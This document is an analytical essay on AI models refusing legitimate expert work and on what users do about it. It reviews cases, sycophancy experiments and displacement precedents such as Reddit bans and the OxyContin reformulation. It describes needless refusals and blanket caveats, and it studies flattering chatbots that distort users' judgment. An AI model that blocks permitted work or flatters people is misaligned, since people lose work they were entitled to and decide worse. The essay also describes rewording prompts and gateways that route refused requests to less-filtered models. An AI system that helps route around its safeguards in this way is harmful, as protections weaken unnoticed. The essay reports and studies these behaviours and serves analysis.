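Rewording the request is the easiest response to a refusal. TechTarget describes a lab exercise at ExtraHop, a threat-detection software company, in which staff asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw. Many of the models refused. After the team reworded the request, most models completed it, but one major model refused every version.

Rewording helped the ExtraHop team, but it also revealed a weakness in the filters. The investigation hadn't changed, so the models that complied after the rewording had been reacting to how it was described. An attacker can learn to reword requests too. Experts who routinely reword requests also make a developer's records less useful, because a successful second attempt looks like an ordinary request and hides the mistaken refusal that made it necessary.

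Rewording causes other problems in an emergency. Nobody knows beforehand which phrase will work on which model, and Paul Giorgi, the ExtraHop vice president who described the exercise, says that models refuse at different points. Delangue told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools "getting your account flagged" in the middle of an incident. Someone who repeatedly rewords a blocked request behaves much like someone testing a filter for weaknesses.

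### Software that changes models by itself

Some security companies now expect refusals and design their products to get around them. Fifteen of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance in July. (A SOC, or security operations center, is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks.) TechTarget reports that the alliance's proposed design keeps a customer's data and rules separate from the AI model, so the software can switch models when one refuses.

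If products that automatically send refused tasks to a different model become common, an analyst may never learn that a model refused. The second model might have weaker safeguards than the first. An analyst who didn't know about the refusal wouldn't complain, cancel anything, or report it in a survey.

A company that wanted to catch most vulnerabilities would use several models even if none of them ever refused. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models found surprisingly different ones.

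Cisco Talos describes options for a security team that wants a model it controls. The team can run one on its own hardware, but the chips may take months to arrive and few teams have the skills. It can rent capacity from a provider that adds no filters of its own, but dedicated capacity is scarce, and shared machines may bring back the filters and confidentiality concerns. It can also keep a hosted model for most work and install a gateway that sends refused prompts to a smaller model under its control. That costs less at the start, but the team has to maintain two systems and make sure prompts work on both. The most speculative option is for an industry to share a model. Members would have to agree on rules for its use, and they would all need it at once in a sector-wide attack.

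Cisco sells security products, and its article treats nearly every refusal in security work as a defect. But it fairly points out that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business. Most organizations don't have that expertise, and Cisco Talos says their analysts go back to doing the work by hand when a model refuses. The article's advice to measure how often models refuse would also help outsiders if companies published the results.

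### Biology

Constantinides and Quick describe the most detailed case from biology in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted a report on a method for preparing patients' samples. The method uses saponin, a soap-like plant substance, to break open human cells so that an enzyme can destroy their DNA. The remaining DNA is mostly from microbes, which makes an infection easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, as did all four open-weight models the pair tried.

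| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | refused | not tried | $0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | not tried | $2.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% | $0.61–0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% | $0.04–0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% | $0.30–0.36 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | not available | $0.07 |

("Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.)

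Constantinides and Quick conclude that the open models gave answers as good as Opus 5's in less time and for a few pennies each. The claim about quality holds up reasonably well, although the open models beat Opus 5 only at an effort setting that they didn't try on Opus 5. The claims about time and price are true only of DeepSeek. Kimi K3 took 19 to 27 minutes, compared with about 7 for Opus 5, and cost up to 99 cents. Quick also wrote the question and graded the answers himself, and one question isn't enough to rank models.

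The Opus 5 result is at least as interesting for the study of displacement as the open-weight results. A researcher whom Opus 5.5 had refused could have switched to Anthropic's older model and received a good answer. So a refusal by a company's newest model doesn't have to send users to a less-safeguarded one, if the company keeps an alternative available and users know about it. Constantinides and Quick instead advise researchers in fields Anthropic considers risky to find a backup model for the tasks Claude refuses.

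The backup doesn't require special hardware. The pair reached every model through OpenRouter, spent $4.59 on the whole comparison, and used the open models as released, without removing any safety training. A biologist with a question about published methods can therefore switch to one of them in a few minutes.

The unpredictability of refusals seems to have bothered Constantinides as much as their number. In the same week, an earlier version of Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a stretch of genetic sequence of a given length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. Researchers can't plan around a filter that changes from day to day, as they could if it always blocked virology.

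Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports secondhand that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that its filters stopped legitimate biologists. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Fortune, 2026).

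Anthropic's reason for the wide margin resembles the problem in cybersecurity. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, started by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with either project could look very much like a request for help with a weapon.

### Medicine and the default of doing nothing

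The same filters affected medical questions. When Anthropic loosened them in August, it said that users would be switched to the weaker model far less often when they asked about symptoms and lab results, and that healthcare professionals would get more support with clinical tasks. Before that, a doctor who asked Fable 5 for help with a test result might well have got her answer from Opus.

Most of these doctors probably did nothing about the blocked requests, because the service switches models by default. According to Anthropic, it reruns a blocked request on Opus in the same conversation, shows a notice, and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus. A doctor who misses the notice could then ask ten harmless questions and get every answer from the weaker model.

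Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks. That is probably right for everyday medical questions, and a doctor in a hurry may accept a slightly weaker answer rather than open another app. Hugging Face and Ng had harder tasks and more reason to look elsewhere.

Companies that test AI models had to decide whether an answer was good enough if it came from the weaker model that takes over when Fable 5 refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that in June, Artificial Analysis counted such answers as Fable 5's own, which produced a blended score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them and switched to the weaker model partway through. A professional who pays for the strongest model must likewise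 decide whether an adequate answer from a weaker one counts as help or as a failure to deliver.

### Whose word the cases rest on

The table lists six cases in which an identifiable person or company describes a refusal. Its example from fiction writing is Grush, the technology writer whose story about aliens Claude had objected to.

| Who | Blocked task | What they did next | Who vouches for the refusal |
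|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Analyzing an attacker's log | Ran an open-weight model, later got verified access | The company |
| Ng | Reviewing his team's own code | Used two open-weight models | Ng |
| techtipsy | Fixing a flaw in a product | Objected to the terms of verified access | One engineer |
| ExtraHop | Investigating an attack in a lab exercise | Reworded the request | One executive |
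| Constantinides and Quick | Researching a laboratory method | Compared an older Claude model with four open-weight ones | Two researchers |
| Grush | Writing a short story | Explained himself, then tried a new conversation | Grush |

Four of the six cases rest on one person's account. The only two in which a refusal led to unfinished work being moved to an open-weight model come from Hugging Face and Ng, who both have an interest in open models. Constantinides and Quick, who have no obvious stake, already had an answer from Opus 5 when they began their comparison. ExtraHop has a less direct interest. Its chief executive argues that defenders shouldn't be tied to a single AI provider, a position that suits companies whose products can switch between several.

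There is little doubt that the refusals happened, even though some of the people reporting them have a stake in open models. Testing firms with no evident stake recorded refusals in large numbers, and Anthropic describes its own filters in similar terms. It is less clear how often professionals responded by switching. Ng writes that a number of security officers have told him they are frustrated with closed models, but frustrated people don't always switch, and these people have a good reason to contact him in particular.

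## How does overcaution change reliance on the assistant?

Overcaution can distort how people use an assistant's answers, but most of the evidence comes from hospital software and forecasting experiments, not chatbots. The evidence about the opposite fault, too much agreement, is more direct. People who talked to flattering chatbots trusted them more and, in some experiments, made worse judgments.

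### Too little reliance, too much, and the right amount

Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A student who would get 60 right alone gains 30 by always following it, so he relies on it too little if he ignores it. A toxicologist who would get 97 right in her own field loses seven by always following it, so she would be relying on it too much. Both would do best to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Nobody can do that perfectly, but people come closer if they check most carefully where the assistant is weakest or where a mistake would do the most harm.

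Satisfaction ratings don't show which of these a user is doing. Someone who accepts a wrong answer without noticing may be happy with it. Nahar's participants, for example, were happier with false answers than with refusals.

### When every answer carries a warning

A caveat helps readers only if it appears more often on answers that need care than on those that don't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers need care. If the assistant puts a caveat on all 1,000, readers learn nothing from it, because the chance that a given answer needs care is still 2%. If it puts caveats on those 20 and mistakenly on 49 others, the chance that an answer with a caveat needs care rises to 29%. Readers can reasonably skip caveats that appear on every answer, but they will then also skip the 20 that matter.

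Prescribing software shows how experts respond to frequent warnings. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, an alert interrupts, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The comparison is inexact, because these alerts protect the patient and so aren't paternalistic towards the doctor.

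Many of those overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Clinicians still accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

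A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on it, for example by ordering a heart test. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, 88.4% of the prescribers surveyed found the alerts at least moderately useful, despite high override rates.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts: they might be overloaded, or they might stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, clinicians overrode more alerts when one patient triggered several, but neither total workload nor repeated exposure to the same alert made a difference. If chatbots are similar, ten caveats in one answer would do more damage than one caveat in each of ten answers.

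Some evidence also comes from workplaces where the number of alerts changed. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues studied 3,277 clinicians whose employer switched to a commercial record system. Interruptions rose sixfold and the alerts became less effective, though the switch probably changed other things too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose doctors got an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the hospital cut the number of alerts by 75%, doctors accepted them more readily.

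Part of that improvement may not be real. If doctors accept four of 48 alerts and the hospital removes 36 that they always ignore, the acceptance rate rises from 8% to 33%, even though nobody is paying more attention. A better test is whether doctors accept more of the remaining alerts than they did before.

Doctors do respond to some warnings. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports on an alert about sinus infections. During the comparison period, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% once doctors saw the alert, and doctors typically dealt with it in seven seconds.

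The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that randomized trials support only alerts that interrupt the doctor, as this one did. It also mentions the closest hospital equivalent of an AI refusal, an alert that was almost impossible to bypass and that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

A chatbot's caveats are even easier to ignore than these alerts, since the user doesn't have to click anything. They are also usually vaguer than advice about one antibiotic. If an assistant tells the nurse to consult a professional after every question about drugs, she can't tell when there is a real reason to doubt its figure.

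### Losing control of a useful tool

People may also abandon a good tool because they can't control it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model perform were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

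*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports three studies in which people had a financial incentive to forecast well and could use either their own forecasts or those of a model built by experts. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true in all three studies, even when the rules severely restricted their changes.

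A refusal leaves the user nothing to modify. An expert can also see when a refusal is needless, so she might lose confidence in the assistant as quickly as the participants lost confidence in the model. But the comparison is loose, because the model in these experiments made inaccurate forecasts and didn't withhold any. Refusals also made no clear difference to how Nahar's participants rated the system overall. And aversion to algorithms is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment.

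How much a user loses by abandoning an assistant depends on what she uses instead. A nurse who looks up a dose in a reference book loses little, since the book is probably more reliable anyway. A programmer who gives up on an assistant because it refused one security question, and does a hundred ordinary tasks by hand, loses much more.

### Leaving things out to avoid a lecture

Users who expect a lecture may leave out whatever they think will trigger it. The nurse could ask only for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, without mentioning the patient who lost count of his tablets. She would probably get the right figure, but it wouldn't tell her what to do for a patient who may have taken too much. If she had mentioned him, the assistant might have told her that he needs a blood test even if he feels well.

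The evidence that overcaution changes what users tell an assistant is thin and consists mostly of individual accounts. The ExtraHop team reworded its request until most models accepted it. The man whose chatbot told him to see a doctor when he mentioned his drinking began to worry about what the company would do with his information. Fable's filters check attachments, so security staff have a reason to remove attack commands from a log before uploading it, even though the model may need to see those commands. None of these accounts shows that anyone got worse advice. An experimenter could test for this by having an assistant lecture half of the participants, then comparing the two groups on how much background they give with their next question and how good the answers are.

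Users may get a more balanced reply if they keep their opinions to themselves. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people told a chatbot which way they were leaning on a decision, and the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that leaning. But fear of a lecture gives users a reason to hide the facts of a case as well as their opinions, and the assistant usually needs those facts.

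### People trust assistants that agree with them

The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues are the strongest reason not to treat users' displeasure as a sign of bad advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

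Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with the approving replies.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
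|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approving ones. In the remaining experiment (801 people), the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted replies more when they thought a human had written them, but flattery affected their judgment just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

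Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of their paper. The experiments therefore compare flattery with condemnation rather than with neutral advice, and part of the gap may come from people who began to doubt themselves after a scolding. In the imagined conflicts, this self-doubt would be an improvement, at least if the Reddit voters were right. In the real ones, nobody knew who was at fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous situations, so a person who became less willing to apologize wasn't necessarily judging worse.

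*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position, respectfully, unless the user gave a good reason to change it. An ordinary version had no special instructions, and the other two were flattering. In one test, a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

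Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, users of the objective version rated it 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, while users of the ordinary version rated it 4.26 and 4.41. Users also found the objective version less respectful, despite its instructions. In another study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

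These results suggest that people dislike a more accurate assistant, but they don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The versions differed in warmth as well as in how readily they agreed, so tone may explain some of the lower approval. In Cox's experiment, polite advice made people less angry than blunt advice, which suggests that an assistant could lose less approval if it disagreed politely.

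### Ordinary flattery does less harm than expected

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence against the more pessimistic conclusions. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, tax calculations and gifts to strangers. Participants said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one, or neither before deciding.

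The ordinary chatbot was somewhat sycophantic, with about 62% of its arguments supporting the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Even a slanted conversation apparently contained enough useful information to help. With the more flattering chatbot, the convergence practically disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than those who hadn't chatted.

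For these decisions, someone who stopped using an assistant because it lectured might lose more accuracy than someone who kept using a mildly flattering one.

Participants also liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less, which seems to contradict Cheng. The results probably differ because the comparisons did. Cheng compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with a model that already flattered people about as much as most commercial assistants do. Naveed and Fain found the same pattern, with approval falling for the objective version but not rising when they added flattery to the ordinary one. Developers may have little to gain from adding flattery, but they risk complaints if they remove the existing flattery.

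### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

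The user ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But the share was far below average when users had apparently acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

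The low ratings are partly circular because the classifier used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. The contrast is still plausible, since people can't mark down a conversation for misleading them if they don't know it did. Users also chose whether to rate their conversations, and nobody rated a more careful reply to the same message. The data therefore show that users often approve of conversations that could mislead them, but don't show whether they would have rejected better ones.

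### What a drop in satisfaction can tell a developer

Users may rate an assistant lower for challenging their account of a quarrel, even when the challenge helps them. A drop in satisfaction after a developer makes a model more cautious therefore does not prove that the caution was excessive.

It doesn't prove that the caution helped, either. The assistants in the sycophancy experiments all engaged with what users said, and the ones that disagreed gave people an objection to think about. A flat refusal gives them no objection, and a standard caveat contains very little. The experiments support telling users they may be wrong, but not refusing to answer them. There are exceptions, such as the man who was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help and later decided it was right. To find out which kind of caution it has added, a developer would have to check whether users reached better decisions.

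### Can experts do without the pushback?

Experts seem to need less protection from a flattering assistant because they can check its answers. A toxicologist will notice if an assistant agrees with a wrong dose. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment in which sycophantic help stopped people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task, but the participants were novices.

But experts are not always right to dismiss a warning. Nearly a third of the overrides by trained clinicians in the Harvard practices were inappropriate. These clinicians were the heaviest overriders, so the usual figure may be lower, but their impatience with an alert didn't prove it was wrong.

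Checking also fails when every statement is true but the selection is biased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (February 2026) describes sycophancy as biasing the evidence people see. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An AI that supplied only examples fitting a person's guess made them less likely to discover the rule and more confident in the guess. Random sequences that fit the true rule worked better because some of them contradicted the guess. An expert who checked each of the AI's examples would have found no errors. A researcher who asks for studies that support her hypothesis could be misled in the same way.

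Heavy users may be less susceptible to AI flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning after a chat than people who used it less, and they may have learned to discount the flattery. However, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in the effects of flattery between people who used AI more and less. Neither experiment compared experts in a subject with novices.

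Expertise also covers only part of a person's life. A toxicologist knows about poisons, but she is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether she was unfair to her sister. Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for harm in conversations about relationships, and Cheng's participants discussed personal conflicts. Experts could benefit from pushback on these subjects as much as anyone. But they complain most about refusals in biology and cybersecurity, where the research on flattery has little relevance. If an assistant won't answer a virologist's question about a published method, the developer has to defend the refusal on the grounds that it protects somebody else, not that people like flattery too much.

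## Do restrictions elsewhere push people to less regulated services?

When a service restricts something, some people move to a less restrictive rival if one exists. Others get around the restriction, stay for other reasons, or give up. Researchers have measured these responses much better for pornography sites, online forums and a painkiller than for AI assistants. In the painkiller case, many people ended up using a deadlier drug.

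### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, laws in 25 US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for example by checking a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of these states. XVideos, a similar Czech-owned site, ignored the laws. People could still reach Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else.

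*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the response to state age-verification laws with Google search data. It used states without such laws to estimate how many searches there would have been if the laws had not taken effect, a method called *synthetic control*. Over three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% below that estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it, searches for VPNs 23.6% above, and searches for "porn" 4.3% above.

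The gain in searches for XVideos made up for only about a third of Pornhub's loss, because Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same main figures. When Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis of each search term with hundreds of different combinations of methods, the fall for Pornhub and the rise for XVideos appeared about 98% of the time, but the increase in VPN searches appeared only 81% of the time.

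Search data probably overstate how much people cut back. Google infers a person's location from their internet address, which a VPN disguises, so someone in Texas who connects through California and searches for Pornhub counts as a Californian. The data also don't include ages, so they can't show how minors responded.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) solves the location problem by using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones, which include visits made through a VPN. Brown and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare devices in states that lost access to Pornhub with devices elsewhere. Before the restrictions, about 50 of every 100 hours spent on the 25 most popular adult sites went to sites that later restricted access. Of those 50 hours, about 30 stayed on the restricted sites, 10 moved to unrestricted ones, and 10 stopped.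 Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and its sister site XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to fringe sites.

The researchers attribute the 30 hours that continued to VPN use, which is probably an overestimate. The records don't show whether a VPN was on, so the 30 hours include all the time that people still spent on restricted sites. From the paper's figures, only about 14 of those hours were on Pornhub. The other 16 were on sites where an age check may have been enough to get in, so some of that time may come from adults who proved their age. Some may also come from sites that hadn't yet restricted anyone, because the researchers decided which sites were restricted partly by testing them in May 2026, although their data end in December 2024.

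People cut their time on the restricted sites by only about a fifth. Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to overcaution, because the laws were meant to stop minors and the people in the panel were all adults. Neither study measured whether anyone was better or worse off as a result.

Louisiana is a useful exception because Pornhub stayed open there and used an age check that revealed only whether the visitor was an adult. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, compared with an average of 34 points across all the states studied. Many adults apparently chose to go elsewhere or do without rather than prove their age. This suggests that requiring verification for access to AI models could also drive users away, although people have more reason to be embarrassed about watching pornography than about asking a toxicology question.

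### Bans on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit banned two of its forums, r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and a large racist forum. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) matched about 25,600 users of the two forums with similar Reddit users who hadn't posted in them. After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. The gap was smaller for the racist forum (19% against 16%), but its users were more likely than their matches to delete their accounts (21% against 13%).

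The users who stayed reduced their use of hateful words on a hand-checked list by more than 80% relative to the matched users, for both forums. Hate speech did not rise significantly in other subreddits that received an influx of these users.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that such figures include what people wrote in the banned forums before the ban, so hate speech falls automatically when those forums disappear, even if nobody behaves differently elsewhere. They studied a later ban, in June 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums but let their members keep their accounts. Outside the closed forums, affected users wrote about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. The ban seems to have improved people's behavior, but by much less than 80%. The most active users of the closed forums also commented 10% more elsewhere on Reddit, so they don't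 seem to have left.

*The Great Ban* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15.6% of the users affected by the 2020 ban left Reddit. Some would surely have left anyway, since 10% to 16% of the matched users in the 2015 study stopped posting without losing a forum. Among those who stayed, toxicity fell by 6.6% on average, but 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic. Few of the angriest users seem to have become more active as well. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) reports that only 16% of users increased both their toxicity and their activity.

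These figures don't cover what people did after leaving Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where the ridicule continued. This is equivalent to about 7% of the r/fatpeoplehate users they had studied, though some people will have chosen new names. The researchers concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

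### Communities that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities to the websites they set up after Reddit acted against them. In February 2020, Reddit stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. It had banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed they would stay lonely because of their looks, in November 2017. The table compares the 120 days on Reddit before it acted with the 120 days after.

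| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts posting on Reddit | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Accounts posting on the new site | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts and comments on Reddit | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts and comments on the new site | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Usernames found on both | 8,651 | 286 |

Based on these counts, roughly 11% to 48% of the people who had posted in r/The_Donald moved to the new sites, compared with somewhere from under 2% to 13% for r/Incels. The low figures count only matching usernames, while the high figures assume that every account on the new sites belonged to a former Reddit user. Most people who had posted in these forums therefore didn't post on the new sites, though some may have gone elsewhere.

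Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that daily posts dropped suddenly relative to the earlier trend around the time of the move, by an amount equal to 55% of the earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. Activity then grew on both sites. Over the full four months, the Trump supporters posted only about 10% less than they had on Reddit, and the incels posted about 15% more, even though both communities had lost most of their members. Protests after the killing of George Floyd probably boosted the Trump site in the last month, and Reddit's counts are incomplete for a few days.

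The new sites were busy because the most active members had moved. People whose usernames appeared on both r/The_Donald and its successor had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit, compared with 37 for all of the forum's users. After the move they typically posted about 43% less, so moving doesn't seem to have made them more active.

Moving off Reddit may have made users more hostile. Among matched users of r/The_Donald who wrote toxic posts both before and after the move, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%. For r/Incels, the rise was about 10% and not statistically significant. Someone who posts 43% less, with a toxic share 32% higher, still writes about 25% fewer toxic posts. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues don't claim to know whether a smaller but more extreme community does less harm, because the link between toxic posts and real-world harm is unclear.

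People who move can also lose their audience. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banning influencers from a platform reduced the attention they received online overall. But it also cites research on Parler, a lightly moderated social network. After Amazon removed Parler from its servers, Parler's users didn't spend less time on fringe platforms overall, presumably because they had others to go to.

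### OxyContin and heroin

The most worrying precedent involves OxyContin, a prescription opioid that people misused by crushing the tablets to snort or inject them. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with tablets that were much harder to crush or dissolve. Heroin was an illegal substitute with similar effects.

In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states where OxyContin misuse was common before the drug was reformulated in 2010 with states where it was rare. Heroin deaths rose much faster after the reformulation in the states where misuse had been common. They attribute a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths to the reformulation. In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), Evans, Lieber and Power estimated that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced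 by a heroin death.

Powell and Pacula reported in 2021 that states with more OxyContin misuse before the change later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl, an even stronger opioid, and in overdose deaths overall. They argue that the new tablets helped illegal drug markets grow, which harmed people who might never have misused OxyContin.

These studies compare places rather than following individuals, so they don't show what share of OxyContin users moved to heroin and what share stopped. States with heavy OxyContin misuse may also have differed in other ways, such as how easily heroin dealers could expand there. The timing and the consistent pattern across states are still strong evidence that the change did serious harm.

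### What decides where people go

A close substitute makes moving more attractive, but most people may still stay. XVideos offered much the same thing as Pornhub, free and without an age check, yet more of the time affected by the restrictions stayed on the restricted sites than moved to rivals. An AI user can similarly stay with the same assistant by rewording a refused request, which worked on most of the models in ExtraHop's exercise. A developer that makes rewording harder without reducing mistaken refusals may therefore send more legitimate users to other models.

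Whether a user can find a close substitute depends on the task. Quick, the molecular biologist, got usable reports on a laboratory method from four open-weight models, all of which he could reach in minutes through one service. A user whose problem only the strongest model can solve has no comparable alternative, and may put up with the refusals or abandon the task.

People also differ in how badly they want what a restriction takes away. Someone dependent on opioids may accept a high risk to keep using them. Many Reddit users had plenty else to read and discuss on the site when their forum closed. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) cites earlier findings that the variety of content on large sites like Reddit discourages people from leaving completely. A general-purpose assistant has a similar advantage, because a programmer who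 can no longer get help with security questions may still want to use the assistant for everything else.

*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared users of the fringe network Gettr who had been banned from Twitter with similar users who had not. The two groups differed only in how active they were on Gettr and whether they stayed. The paper concludes that a ban makes people wholly dependent on fringe platforms. On this evidence, suspending an AI user's account is more likely to cause lasting displacement than refusing a request, because a user who is refused can still come back.

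The average share of users who move can be misleading if the most harmful people are the most likely to move. Restrictions that are easy to get around mostly stop people who don't care much, who may not be the dangerous ones. Only a minority of r/The_Donald's posters moved, but they included some of its most prolific members. If the few people who want an AI model's help with an attack are also the most persistent, a refusal may discourage many curious or legitimate users while hardly delaying the attackers.

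### Where the comparison with AI assistants fails

These restrictions targeted the activity itself, whereas overcaution mostly affects people nobody meant to stop. A ban on a hate forum succeeds if a member gives up posting, but if a toxicologist gives up on a legitimate question, she loses the answer and nobody is safer. If she moves to an open-weight model, her question is as harmless there as it was on the first service, so her move isn't comparable to someone switching from OxyContin to heroin. Any added danger has to come from something else, such as a worse answer or what else she later does with that model.

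The OxyContin change was in one respect better designed than an overcautious AI filter. The new tablets blocked a way of misusing the drug, but patients could still swallow them whole as prescribed. An AI filter often can't block misuse without also blocking ordinary use, because a defender and an attacker may type the same request and need the same answer.

An AI refusal also usually blocks one request, while Pornhub blocked all access. The 2020 Reddit ban is a closer comparison because it closed some forums but let their users keep using the rest of the site. If AI users respond similarly, most will keep their usual assistant and take only the blocked questions elsewhere. For example, a company could keep most of the toxicologists who use its assistant but lose much of its toxicology traffic.

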